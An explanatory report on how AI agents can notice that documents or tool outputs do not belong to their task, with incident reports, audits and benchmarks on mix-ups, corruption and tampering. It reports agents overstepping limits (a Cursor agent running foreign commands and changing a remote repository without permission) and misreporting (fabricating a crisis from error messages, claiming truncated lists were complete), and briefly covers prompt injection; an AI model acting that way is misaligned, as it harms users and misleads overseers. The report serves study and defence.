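# How AI agents can notice that a document or tool output does not belong to the task

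## What can go wrong with an agent's inputs, and what a check can compare

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act: open files, search a document collection, query a database, edit text, send a message. Most of what an agent reads during a job comes from somewhere other than the person who set the job, and some of it is wrong for the purpose. A file may concern another customer or predate a correction. A bad scan may have garbled it, or somebody may have altered it on purpose. A context integrity check is a test of whether such material belongs to the task, is intact and comes from its purported source. The model can make the check as it reads, or software around the model can make it before the material gets that far. Cryptographic proof of origin gives either of them something firmer to go on. ("Contextual integrity" is a different idea, from Helen Nissenbaum's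 theory of privacy, and concerns whether information flows in keeping with the norms of its setting.)

### How material reaches the model

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

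Anthropic's developer documentation describes the same cycle in a small job. A user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model has the harness run the tests and reads that three fail. It then reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, sees them pass and reports back. The model bases each decision on text from an earlier step.

A tool return is what a program, database or web service sends back after the agent calls it. The context is everything the model can read at a given step: instructions, conversation, files, retrieved passages and tool returns. In Anthropic's system, the context does not reset between steps, and the harness replaces older messages with a summary when the context nears its size limit. A wrong document that enters early therefore stays in the context for the rest of the job, possibly as a line in a summary that no longer names the file.

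Many agents also search a document collection and answer from the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) built a typical version in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*. Software cuts every document into passages of about 500 characters, then converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It adds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's to the model's context, and the model answers from them. No step checks whether a passage comes from the document the user had in mind.

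Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, define an agent's history after i steps as hᵢ = (a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ, oᵢ), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. The agent picks its next action from the task and this history. Each observation consists of its content and the channel it came through. The history holds only partial observations of the files and the outside world, not their true state. An agent that reads "this lease is current" has only a claim about the lease, and it would need another observation to find out whether the claim is true.

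Labels are of limited help with this. The Codex harness tags messages with a role, such as "system" or "user", which indicates how much weight they should carry. But the model reads them all as one sequence of tokens, the small fragments into which software cuts text. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model draws no inherent line between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of its context over others, but this gives it a learned tendency, not a built-in boundary. The article is about attackers who hide commands in documents, but the missing boundary also matters when a document contains no commands and is simply the wrong one, because it enters the context with the same status the right one would have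 had.

### One lease and several ways to get it wrong

Suppose a property lawyer asks an agent to amend the lease of a client, Alder Court Dental Ltd, so that the tenant must give six months' notice to leave early instead of three. The firm also acts for an unrelated company called Alder Court Dental Care Ltd, and the agent searches the firm's files and retrieves that company's lease by mistake. The lease is real and complete, with an early termination clause where one would expect it, and the agent drafts a sound amendment to it without noticing that it belongs to the other company.

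In a mix-up, the agent receives genuine, undamaged material that belongs to another task, person, client or version. A stale version is also a mix-up. For example, the agent might receive the right company's 2019 lease without the changes the parties agreed to in 2024.

Such mix-ups can happen in ordinary conditions. When Reuter and colleagues ran their standard pipeline on 362 non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong agreement. In one case, a question about a company called Evelozcity's agreement returned the heading of ROI Corporation's. Legal experts on the team suspected that boilerplate was the cause, since such agreements differ in little beyond names and dates. Splitting documents into passages makes the problem worse, because a clause on page six seldom repeats the names on page one. Adding a summary of about 150 characters, often naming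 the parties, to the start of every passage roughly halved the rate of wrong-document passages across the team's four sets of legal documents.

Corruption is accidental damage or error in material that was meant for the task. For example, the agent gets the right lease, but the scanning software has misread a rent of £48,000 as £43,000 or dropped a page. Tampering is deliberate, as when someone with access to the folder changes the account into which the tenant pays rent or swaps the whole file. The text can be identical in both cases, but the cause matters when designing a check. Accidental errors do not adapt to the check, whereas an attacker who knows that it compares names and dates will get those right.

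All of these can be silent faults, meaning wrong material that arrives in the expected format with no error message. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses fault injection, which replaces a correct input with a wrong one at a known point and records what the agent does. Its faults include tool errors, calls to the wrong tool, and tool returns with modified content. A tool error leaves an error status in the log. Modified content shows up as a difference from a clean run of the same task, which an agent at work does not have. Agents miss silent faults far more often than announced ones. In tests by Kraishan (2026), reported in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, against 91.3% with an explicit error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe what tends to follow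 as "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and builds an answer on it.

### Belonging, intactness, origin and truth

Calling a document "bad" can mean any of four things, and a check for one can be useless for detecting the others.

Relevance is the hardest to define. In search engineering, a relevant passage is one that resembles the query, and by that standard the other company's lease is highly relevant. The lawyer needs a stricter standard, which is that the document belongs to this task. Intactness and origin have settled definitions in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The glossary lists several senses of integrity, and the useful one here covers accidental as well as malicious alteration, since a scanner can alter a document by accident. It defines authenticity as the property that data originated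 from its purported source. Truth is whether the statements in the document are correct.

A lease can pass any three of these tests and fail the fourth:

| What the agent receives | Belongs to the task | Intact | From its claimed source | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complete lease of Alder Court Dental Care Ltd, from the firm's files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The right lease, from the firm's files, with one page missing and every remaining statement correct | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
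| A word-for-word copy of the right lease, from a stranger posing as the landlord's solicitor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The right lease, unaltered since signing, with a floor area that the surveyor got wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The stranger's copy does no harm this time, but it gives the agent no reason to rely on the next attachment from the same address. The surveyor's mistake may not concern the agent, whose job is to amend the lease as it stands. A context integrity check examines whether an input belongs to the task, whether it is intact, and where it came from. It does not cover whether the input is true, although a false statement is often a clue to one of the other faults.

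Part of the confusion arises because research fields use different terms for the same input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, observe that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" in work on citation, "context" in work on RAG and a "taint source" in security. They also separate influence from support, since a tool return can shape a decision without justifying it. The wrong lease, for example, shaped the amendment but supports nothing about the client's contract. Security writing emphasizes an input's origin, but Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that a remedy would have to verify context as well as content. They point out that agents must observe untrusted sources to be useful, and that the observing step lacks authentication and integrity.

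### What a check can compare the material with

Reading the other company's lease on its own does not reveal that it is the wrong lease. Tool outputs pose the same problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies web services that ignore part of a query, such as a misnamed filter, and return a plausible count of the wrong things. Inspecting such a response more closely does not help, because it is well formed and internally consistent. A check has to compare the material with something else, and there are six candidates.

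An agent can compare the material with the request when both give an identifier, such as a full company name, a file number or a date. This check takes the least work and is the natural one for mix-ups. It fails when the request is vague ("the Alder Court lease") or the passage has lost its heading. It also misses an outdated version unless the request states which version the lawyer wants.

An agent can check an input against other material in its context if at least two items bear on the same fact and came to it independently. If an earlier email mentions a rent of £48,000 and the lease has £61,500, something is wrong, though the mismatch alone does not show which of the two is at fault. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines how much fault-injection tests can prove, notes that later tool calls may contradict an injected error before it affects the work, only afterward, or never. An agent that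 misses an error despite having contradicting evidence in its context is careless in a way that an agent without such evidence is not.

A check can compare an input with the model's own knowledge, but only if the model already knows the right value or can work it out. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) contrasts two settings. In one, a calculator sometimes returns a result that is off by one or two, and the model can redo the sum. In the other, a chemistry tool sometimes returns a different molecule's structure, or a property value that is off by 0.5–3%, and the model cannot recompute the correct output. A private lease is like the chemistry case because the model has never seen it and can detect only obvious oddities, such as a shop rent of £48 a year.

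An input can be checked against **a rule about valid values**, but someone has to state in advance a requirement that every correct input meets and that faulty ones tend to break. For example, a lease should not end before it begins. That rule catches some scanning errors but no mix-ups, because the other company's lease meets it too. Dip and colleagues use a stronger kind of rule for counts, in which the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. If the service ignores the condition, the sum comes out wrong. Testing the rule takes extra queries to the same service, and these queries supply the outside evidence.

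The comparison needs a second source that did not copy the error from the first, and a way to decide which of the two to trust. For the lease, that source might be the land registry's copy, or the client, reached by phone. An agent may not use such a source even when one is available. In Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, every case contained a misleading claim, for instance that a payment address was out of date, and a way for the agent to check it. Agents still followed the false claim to the wrong result in 3,206 of 3,850 runs. The team refined these stress tests over several rounds using feedback from earlier runs, and the figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

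A **signed record of origin** is one form of provenance, a record of where material came from and what happened to it on the way. A check can use it only if the issuer signed the material when issuing it and whoever checks has a trustworthy way to recognise the signature. Signatures and hashes (short fingerprints that change when the file does) can reveal that material was altered or that someone impersonated its issuer. They do not show that the material is true, as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard for signed media histories, acknowledges in its explainer. They also do not show that it belongs to the task, since the other company's lease could carry a valid signature.

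To check whether material belongs to a task, an agent needs a binding, which is a checkable link between the material and the request, person or task it was issued for. Agents already have a limited one. In Codex, every tool return carries the identifier of the call that produced it, so the harness can match returns to calls, which guards against two returns being swapped. This doesn't help the lawyer, because the return matches the search call but contains the wrong file. Catching that error would require a binding between the file and the client.

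### Hits, false alarms and recovery

Two numbers describe how well a check tells faulty inputs from sound ones. The hit rate is the share of faulty inputs that the agent or check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound inputs that it flags. Both are needed because a check that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Dip and colleagues, for example, showed a second language model the results of their consistency queries and had it judge whether each run contained a fault. It flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones.

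Recovery means reaching the correct result despite a faulty input, whether or not the agent mentions that anything was wrong. Kraishan measured it separately from noticing. For noticing, a judge model read what the agent wrote after the faulty return and decided whether the agent had treated it as a problem. Recovery depended only on whether the agent's end state matched the one the same model reached in a run without the fault. An agent might reopen the lease folder for some other reason, pick up the right file and finish correctly without noticing the mistake. Or it might notice the extra word in the company's name, stop, and ask the lawyer which company the instruction concerns. Most lawyers would welcome that question, but it counts as noticing without recovery.

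## What incident reports and audits of working systems show

Deployed systems sometimes give people and models the wrong material. In the best-documented cases, shared infrastructure passed one customer's data to another, and the company responsible explained how it happened. Reports from users of AI agents are harder to interpret, because a model can also invent text that looks like it came from someone else.

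### Responses that reached the wrong customer

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that the company's servers used to fetch user data from a cache of recently used data. The servers reused a pool of open connections to the cache, each with one queue for requests and another for responses. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it.

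Usually this caused an error and the user had to try again. But sometimes the leftover data matched the type the new request expected, so it looked valid even though it belonged to someone else. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a change to its server that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made such mix-ups more likely.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and then found that the bug might also have exposed payment information, including names, addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Some subscription emails had gone to the wrong people. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch, searched its logs for affected users and added a check that data from the cache matches the user who requested it. This check is a binding, and it catches a record that has the right format but belongs to another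 user.

Google Cloud had a similar fault in September 2025, this time with language model output. Its Vertex AI service gives customers access to models from several companies. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some internal proxies, which relay traffic between customers and models, mishandled requests with a particular standard header. The proxies then mismatched requests and responses on a connection, sending the response meant for one request as the answer to a later one. Google discovered the problem on September 23. It fixed the connection to Anthropic's Claude models by September 26 and all others by September 28, and added tests and alerts to catch a recurrence. Its own Gemini models were not affected.

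A misrouted response can do more harm when it goes to an agent than when a person reads it in a chat, because the agent's harness could run a command meant for another customer's job.

A bug at Asana, which makes project-management software, could have put other companies' files into a model's context. Asana runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. On June 4, 2025, Asana found that the server could expose one organisation's data to users in another, and took the server offline. People typically use this server through a chat interface with a language model (UpGuard, 2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists comments, task details and uploaded files among the data at risk, and reports Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. A model that received another firm's project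 plan would have seen an ordinary plan in the usual format, in which only the names might have looked odd.

### Leak or invention?

Other reports lack a company's confirmation. In April 2026, Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reportedly gave a user someone else's résumé during a routine task, including the person's name, phone number and work history. The source is OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage in the organisation's database of AI incidents. It describes the data as authentic, mentions legal action and suggests a failure to keep users' data or sessions apart, but includes no account from Moonshot. If the résumé was authentic, the model did not invent it, though it could have memorised it from its training data. That would be a privacy problem but not a mix-up between sessions.

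The evidence is also incomplete for a possible leak between users during an outage of Anthropic's Claude models on June 5, 2026. *AI API security* (2026), a blog post by the browser security vendor cside, reports that developers received answers unrelated to their prompts and that, in one widely shared case, a stranger's task appeared in a user's response. Anthropic's status page recorded "elevated errors" for about three hours but did not mention a leak, and cside treats the leak as unconfirmed.

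The most detailed user reports concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In July 2026 a user called canardleteer reported in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed* that an agent working on a Rust project on a Linux machine had received the context of a stranger's session, which was for a PHP project, in Chinese, on a Mac.

According to the user's log, the agent searched and edited files in the Rust project and ran its tests. Then, with no new message from the user, it tried to open a file under `/Users/pcy/`, a Mac-style path that did not exist on the Linux machine. When that failed, it searched for the file by name, tried the same path again and tried to list folders that did not exist. It then tried an iCloud folder and a Windows drive, and finally wrote a design document in Chinese for the PHP project. Every attempt to reach these files failed, but the agent did not return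 to the Rust project or ask the user about them. Another user in the thread reported that Cursor had started work on unrelated projects and changed a remote code repository without permission.

Cursor replied that nothing had leaked and that the model had hallucinated the other project, meaning it had made up plausible but false content. The company opened a ticket after the user posted the log, but the thread doesn't include the outcome.

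Cursor explained its reasoning in more detail in an earlier thread from spring 2026, *Cross-session content leakage*. A Windows user asked about a serial port and got back Mac file paths, another person's Windows folder and unfamiliar terminal output. The agent then ran some of the foreign commands on the user's computer. Cursor traced the request and found a single user on a single host, with no other session mixed in. It pointed out that every foreign path produced a "file not found" error, and argued that a real leak would have led to real files.

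The argument about file paths is weak. If text from a stranger's session had leaked into the context, it would have named files on the stranger's computer. The agent would have looked for them on the user's computer and found nothing, just as it did. The errors show that the agent did not fetch the stranger's files, but they do not show where the paths came from. Canardleteer's main argument, that the details were too specific to be invented, is also weak because language models readily invent specific names and folders. The server trace is stronger evidence. But the Vertex AI fault arose in proxies between the customer and the model, and Cursor's replies do not make clear whether its trace covered that section.

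In some of these cases, the model more likely invented the stray text than received it through a mix-up. In June 2026, a user reported in the thread *Foreign code in agent response* that a tutorial for a different web framework had appeared halfway through an answer. Cursor found only that user's account in the logs, and the inserted text was generic teaching code of a kind common on the web. An older, unconfirmed report, *Chat responses leaking other user's content?*, looks more like a mix-up. A user who asked about page design got an answer about YAML, a configuration file format, after pressing Stop and resubmitting the request. Cancelled requests also triggered the ChatGPT fault of 2023, but the user added that stopping a request did not always lead to an unrelated answer.

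Cursor admitted to the Windows user that, from the outside, "a hallucination and a real leak look the same". A check on incoming material, for example one that uses signed session identifiers, could catch text that leaked from another session, but not text the model made up, because that text never came in as input. In either case, the harness could compare each tool call with the folder the user had opened. A request for a Mac folder on a Linux machine would fail that comparison.

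### Errors that a model turned into plausible text

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the fullest record of silent faults in one working system. Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac, with about 40 scheduled jobs that read articles and notes, call language models and send digests through messaging apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed but every automated indicator showed no problem.

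In one case, a nightly job was looking for common themes in about 290 notes. One set of model calls extracted points from the notes, and a later call combined them. A malformed character in text from a web page cut a request short, and the server rejected it with an error. The script printed the error message to the same output stream from which it collected the model's results, so it cached "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as a finding. In the second stage, the model received a set of such messages with a request for themes, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system delivered this to the user as a routine digest.

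The most important fix was a single operator in the script that sent error messages to a separate stream. Wu also had the script clean up malformed characters and added instructions to the prompts against making things up.

In another case, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model answered that it had received a follow-up task about the alert and told the user to give a scheduling program full access to the disk. The alert was genuine but did not belong to that conversation. The system now tags alerts and removes them before the model reads the history. In a third case, a job added a list of research papers to the context with no explanation of why they were there, and the model inferred that the user's own project had just been released.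 Wu responded by labeling each source with one of five credibility levels.

Wu argues that in all these cases the model did what it was trained to do and the fault lay in the context it received. The repairs support this, because they stopped bad material at its source. But in the first case the context included the words "HTTP Error", which the model could have reported. Agents in Kraishan's experiments seldom missed an explicit error. Wu's model may have written an analysis instead of reporting the error because the error appeared where findings should have been and the model's instructions were to find a theme.

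A person reading the system's output was the first to catch roughly 70% of the silent failures. For instance, the operator would notice that a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks, but most of the incidents triggered none of them. The tests caught almost none of the silent failures partly because a failure that a test catches right away does not count as silent and is left out of the record. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive operator.

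The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, the operating system blocked both a backup to an external disk and several of the tools Wu was using to find out why the backup had failed. Those tools returned nothing, and the diagnostic software recorded the empty results as normal. Wu's tools now report a blocked request separately from an empty result.

Checks can fail silently too. In Wu's system, 67 of them ran for months without testing anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field, found nothing and counted each as a pass. Wu discovered this by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing no alarm. A language model that reviews the system's output from the previous day found real faults, including one fabrication, but it also reported a complete text as cut off.

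Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks would not have fully caught any of them and would have given a partial warning in two. The checks added afterwards blocked a repeat, at least in part, in 13 of the 15. In 12 cases the original checks had missed the fault because nobody had thought to test for anything like it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites the fabricated crisis as a reason to have software check tool returns before an agent relies on them.

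All of this evidence comes from one system with one operator. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The sequence of events in each incident is therefore more useful to other developers than the percentages.

### Tools that return part of the record

An agent's tools can also leave out information without failing in the usual sense. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that lets agents query scientific databases. A query passes through a wrapper, which is code that puts the agent's request into the right form, and then through the API, which is the database's interface for other programs. Either one can drop information that a person would see on the database's website.

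The team drew a random sample of 63 databases and other resources, which ToolUniverse reaches through more than 285 tools. An AI agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree. The team turned each suspicion into a query with a specific input, such as the accession number of a protein. A second agent answered the query, and the first judged from the log whether the suspected fault had appeared. Each confirmed suspicion got four more queries, and each of the others got two more. The team did not tell the second agent to look for faults, because they wanted to see what it would do unprompted.

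Two authors then checked 15 of the 63 resources by hand, repeating the tests for 198 cases. They confirmed 91 silent failures, 52 of them in an API and 25 in a wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 instances), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20).

| Resource | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| BiGG Models (models of metabolism) | The organism field comes back empty for one model, although the website shows the organism elsewhere | API |
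| AMPSphere (antimicrobial peptides) | The predicted activity of each peptide is missing | API |
| ClinVar (human genetic variants) | A field showing which submissions count towards the overall classification is missing | Wrapper |
| ChIP-Atlas (data on gene regulation) | A search returns similar names instead of exact matches, and cannot tell a molecule from its chemically modified form | The resource itself |

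The ChIP-Atlas fault is a mix-up, since the agent gets an intact record for the wrong molecule. Most of the others are closer to corruption, because the record is the right one but part of it is missing. Some of the 91 are neither, such as when a database offers an analysis on its website that programs cannot request. The agent then lacks a capability but has not received a faulty input.

Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally told the user about explicit problems, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a list might be incomplete. With the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, for example, the agent received a capped number of results and claimed the list was complete. A shortened list looks like a full one unless the tool also returns the total.

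The team tested only suspected faults and confirmed 91 of 198, or 46%, so this figure is not the share of scientific queries that fail silently. The paper describes the selection of the 15 resources once as random and once as based on documented problems, and it warns that its proportions are not representative. The audit establishes that such faults exist in tools scientists can use today, and that most of the confirmed ones arose before the agent had read anything.

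### Damage that agents pass on to later steps

Agents also produce faulty inputs. When one agent makes errors in a file, another agent may later read that file with no sign of what is wrong. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark is a simulation, but it uses real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

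Measuring damage normally requires a correct version of every edited file. The benchmark avoids this by using edits that can be undone. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts. Each run consists of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and each edit starts from the files the previous one produced.

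The score after k edits is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₖ/₂),

where s is the original document, ŝₖ/₂ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. Each field has its own measure. For a recipe, software compares ingredients, steps and tips. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g costs nothing, but changing 200 g to 800 g costs a lot.

After 20 edits, the average score across all 19 models had fallen by about half. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, ended at 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%. The paper's figure of 25% of content damaged comes from these three scores, and it is a loss on a weighted score, not the share of words that were wrong. Results varied widely by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

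Models often went through several round trips with almost no loss and then lost 10 points or more in a single one. These large losses accounted for about 80% of all the damage, so a user who finds the first few edits sound learns little about the next. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Counting the entries in a ledger before and after an edit would expose a deletion, but not a changed amount.

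Irrelevant files lowered scores. By default, the context included documents on the same subject that the task did not need, such as the charity's policy on reimbursements. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Giving four models tools to read files, write files and run code also lowered their final scores, by 6 points on average. Laban and colleagues note that they used a basic harness and that a better one might give better results.

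The 25% figure will date quickly. GPT 4o, from November 2024, finished at 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, at 71.5%, so models released since then may well do less damage. The tasks are also demanding, since each requires the model to restructure a whole document. But even if models improve, the next agent in the chain still receives a well-formed file from a trusted folder, and it has nothing to compare the file with unless someone has kept the original.

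### What case reports leave out

None of the incident reports gives the total number of requests, so we can't calculate how often requests returned the wrong data. OpenAI's 1.2% is the share of active subscribers whose payment details others might have seen. Google describes the number of misrouted responses only as limited, and Asana's estimate counts customers, not requests. These figures also can't be used to estimate how often a check would raise a false alarm, because that depends on how many sound inputs it would have to examine.

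Public reports leave out mix-ups that nobody noticed. Wu notes that the 22 incidents could not include a failure that was still undetected when the study ended. Cursor's users became suspicious because they saw Mac paths on a Linux or Windows machine, or text in the wrong language. A lawyer acting for Alder Court Dental Ltd would find no such clue in the lease of Alder Court Dental Care Ltd. The mix-ups most likely to fool an agent are also the least likely to alarm a person, so public reports probably overrepresent strange cases.

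Privacy harm is also easier to report than bad work. A leak of personal data has identifiable victims, and both OpenAI and Asana contacted those affected. When an agent uses the wrong file and no private data gets out, the result is a bad draft, which someone may correct without asking what caused it. The same bias can shape the account of a single incident. The OECD's summary of the Kimi case classifies the harm as a violation of rights and covers the person whose résumé appeared on a stranger's screen, but not whether the stranger's task was done correctly.

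## Experiments that give models the wrong document

Experiments can measure how often models answer from the wrong document, which incident reports do not show. Researchers choose the question, the right document and the wrong one, so they can count the answers that come from each document and change one thing at a time to find out why. Most of these experiments use public records so that there is a known correct answer. Most of the wrong documents are genuine ones that an ordinary search could return. A later section covers documents that attackers plant.

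### How a search picks the wrong file

A RAG system picks the passages whose lists of numbers are closest to the question's. Those lists, called vectors, come from an embedding model, a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between the question's vector q and a passage's vector p is the cosine of the angle between them:

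cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom cancels out the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. The score is 1 when the directions are the same and much lower for unrelated texts.

A client's name or a year affects this score only if it appears in the passage, and even then it is a small part of the text. Suppose both Alder Court leases contain the same standard clause on early termination, which refers to "the Tenant" without naming the company. The two passages then differ only in the notice period, so their scores will be almost equal. The wrong passage may even score higher. The lawyer's request mentions six months' notice, so if the other company's lease already has six months, its clause will match better than the client's, which has three.

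The wrong document most similar to the right one tends to be the most dangerous. A lease with the same form and vocabulary as the right one gets through both the search and a casual reading. A warehouse lease would score lower in the search, and its loading bays would look out of place if it did reach the model.

Legal texts are especially prone to this, as Reuter and colleagues found with their non-disclosure agreements. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark of documents that change over time, includes a question about which product code replaced 3204.13.00 in a 2015 update to Bangladeshi customs law. The model Kimi gave the right code when it received the amending order. When Kimi had to rely on a search, the search returned two neighbouring orders instead. Kimi read those correctly and reported that it could see no such change.

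A cautious system may refuse to answer when the search fails in this way. *Beyond the Document* (2026) tests software that packages a document with its supporting evidence so that the recipient can ask questions about it. For a package on Apple's finances, 40 of the questions asked for figures such as revenue or net income in a particular period and filing. The package held many near-duplicate figures, and the offline version of the software found nearby amounts but not the requested ones. It answered none of the 40 correctly, but in 114 of 120 attempts it replied that the proposal did not state the figure instead of giving a wrong number. The hosted version, which selected records differently, answered all 40 correctly.

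Corrections can be harder to find than the statements they correct. *Knowing the Store* (2026) examines the stored memory that some agents search for facts from earlier work. Some records mark a value as forbidden, for instance because someone has retracted it. A similarity search that returned five records found only 54 of the 104 such records relevant to the test questions. Fetching inactive records by attribute name raised this to 85. A similarity search for a question about notice periods could also miss a letter asking the firm to disregard the March draft of a lease, because the letter resembles the question much less than the draft does.

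### The right statement among its neighbours

A better search would not remove the whole problem, because a model can have the right document and still answer from a similar one. Seekr, a company that sells AI software to large organisations, published a study of this in November 2026. According to Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, the company put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It chose these statements because they are public, have checkable answers and resemble the near-identical records that businesses keep, such as contract revisions and quarterly filings. Each model answered under three conditions:

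| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% correct | 92.5% correct |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| The results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

The last row has a different denominator because it leaves out questions that the models did not answer. According to a note in the study, most of the gap in that row arose because the search selected the wrong record. The drop of 5 to 10 points in the middle row happened with the right statement in the context.

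Adding the other years' statements reduced the number of questions Llama answered correctly, out of 80, by a net eight and the number Qwen answered correctly by a net four. The drop for Qwen is weak evidence of an effect, because even if none of its answers improved, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. Eight would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, though the evidence for Llama is weaker if some of its answers improved while others got worse.

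According to Seekr, accuracy dropped because the models relied on a similar statement even though they had the right one. It bases this on attribution, which traces the source that shaped an answer. The accuracy figures alone do not establish this explanation, because extra statements also make the context longer, which might cause a model to misread a row of the right statement. A test that added the same amount of unrelated text would help show whether the similarity of the statements or the longer context caused the drop.

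A wrong answer that matches a figure from another year also doesn't prove that the model used that year's statement. Annual accounts commonly print last year's figures beside this year's, so the same number can appear in two statements. *GT-FENG* (2026) measured this ambiguity in nine models' answers about state rules for unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. At first, 575 wrong Medicaid answers matched only other states' values on the list of reference values. With a longer list, the number fell to 325. About 40% of that drop reflected a real association between the wrong answers and the records of the state in the question. Some answers that looked like another state's rule were therefore probably the right state's figures from another record.

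Ben Faircloth, who wrote the study, leads AI strategy and research at Seekr, which has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion. *The Hallucination Tax*, a Seekr marketing paper, urges firms to buy software that scores how much each source influenced an output, and recommends Seekr's own product. That interest is no reason to dismiss the figures, but an independent team should repeat the test with more questions and newer models.

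An audit of chatbots that answer questions about the news also found that failing to find the right source caused more errors than misreading it. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers asked the chatbots questions based on BBC News reports in six languages every day from February 9 to 22, 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it answered from a different source on the same theme. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. News stories differ from one another more than annual accounts do, which may be why these chatbots had less trouble once they had the right text.

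More recent models also confuse versions of the same record. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests agents on company records that change over time. In one case, a revised memo corrected a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a value of 23, while an entry in the company's notes still gave 32. The question asked for the value in the new row, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the evaluation, answered 34. In another case, the model gave the current deadline correctly but repeated it when asked for the deadline before the revision. The records contained the correct value in both cases, though these are individual examples and don't show how often such errors occur.

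### When the documents do not contain the answer

A search can also return material that is on the right subject but does not settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how models respond to such material. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

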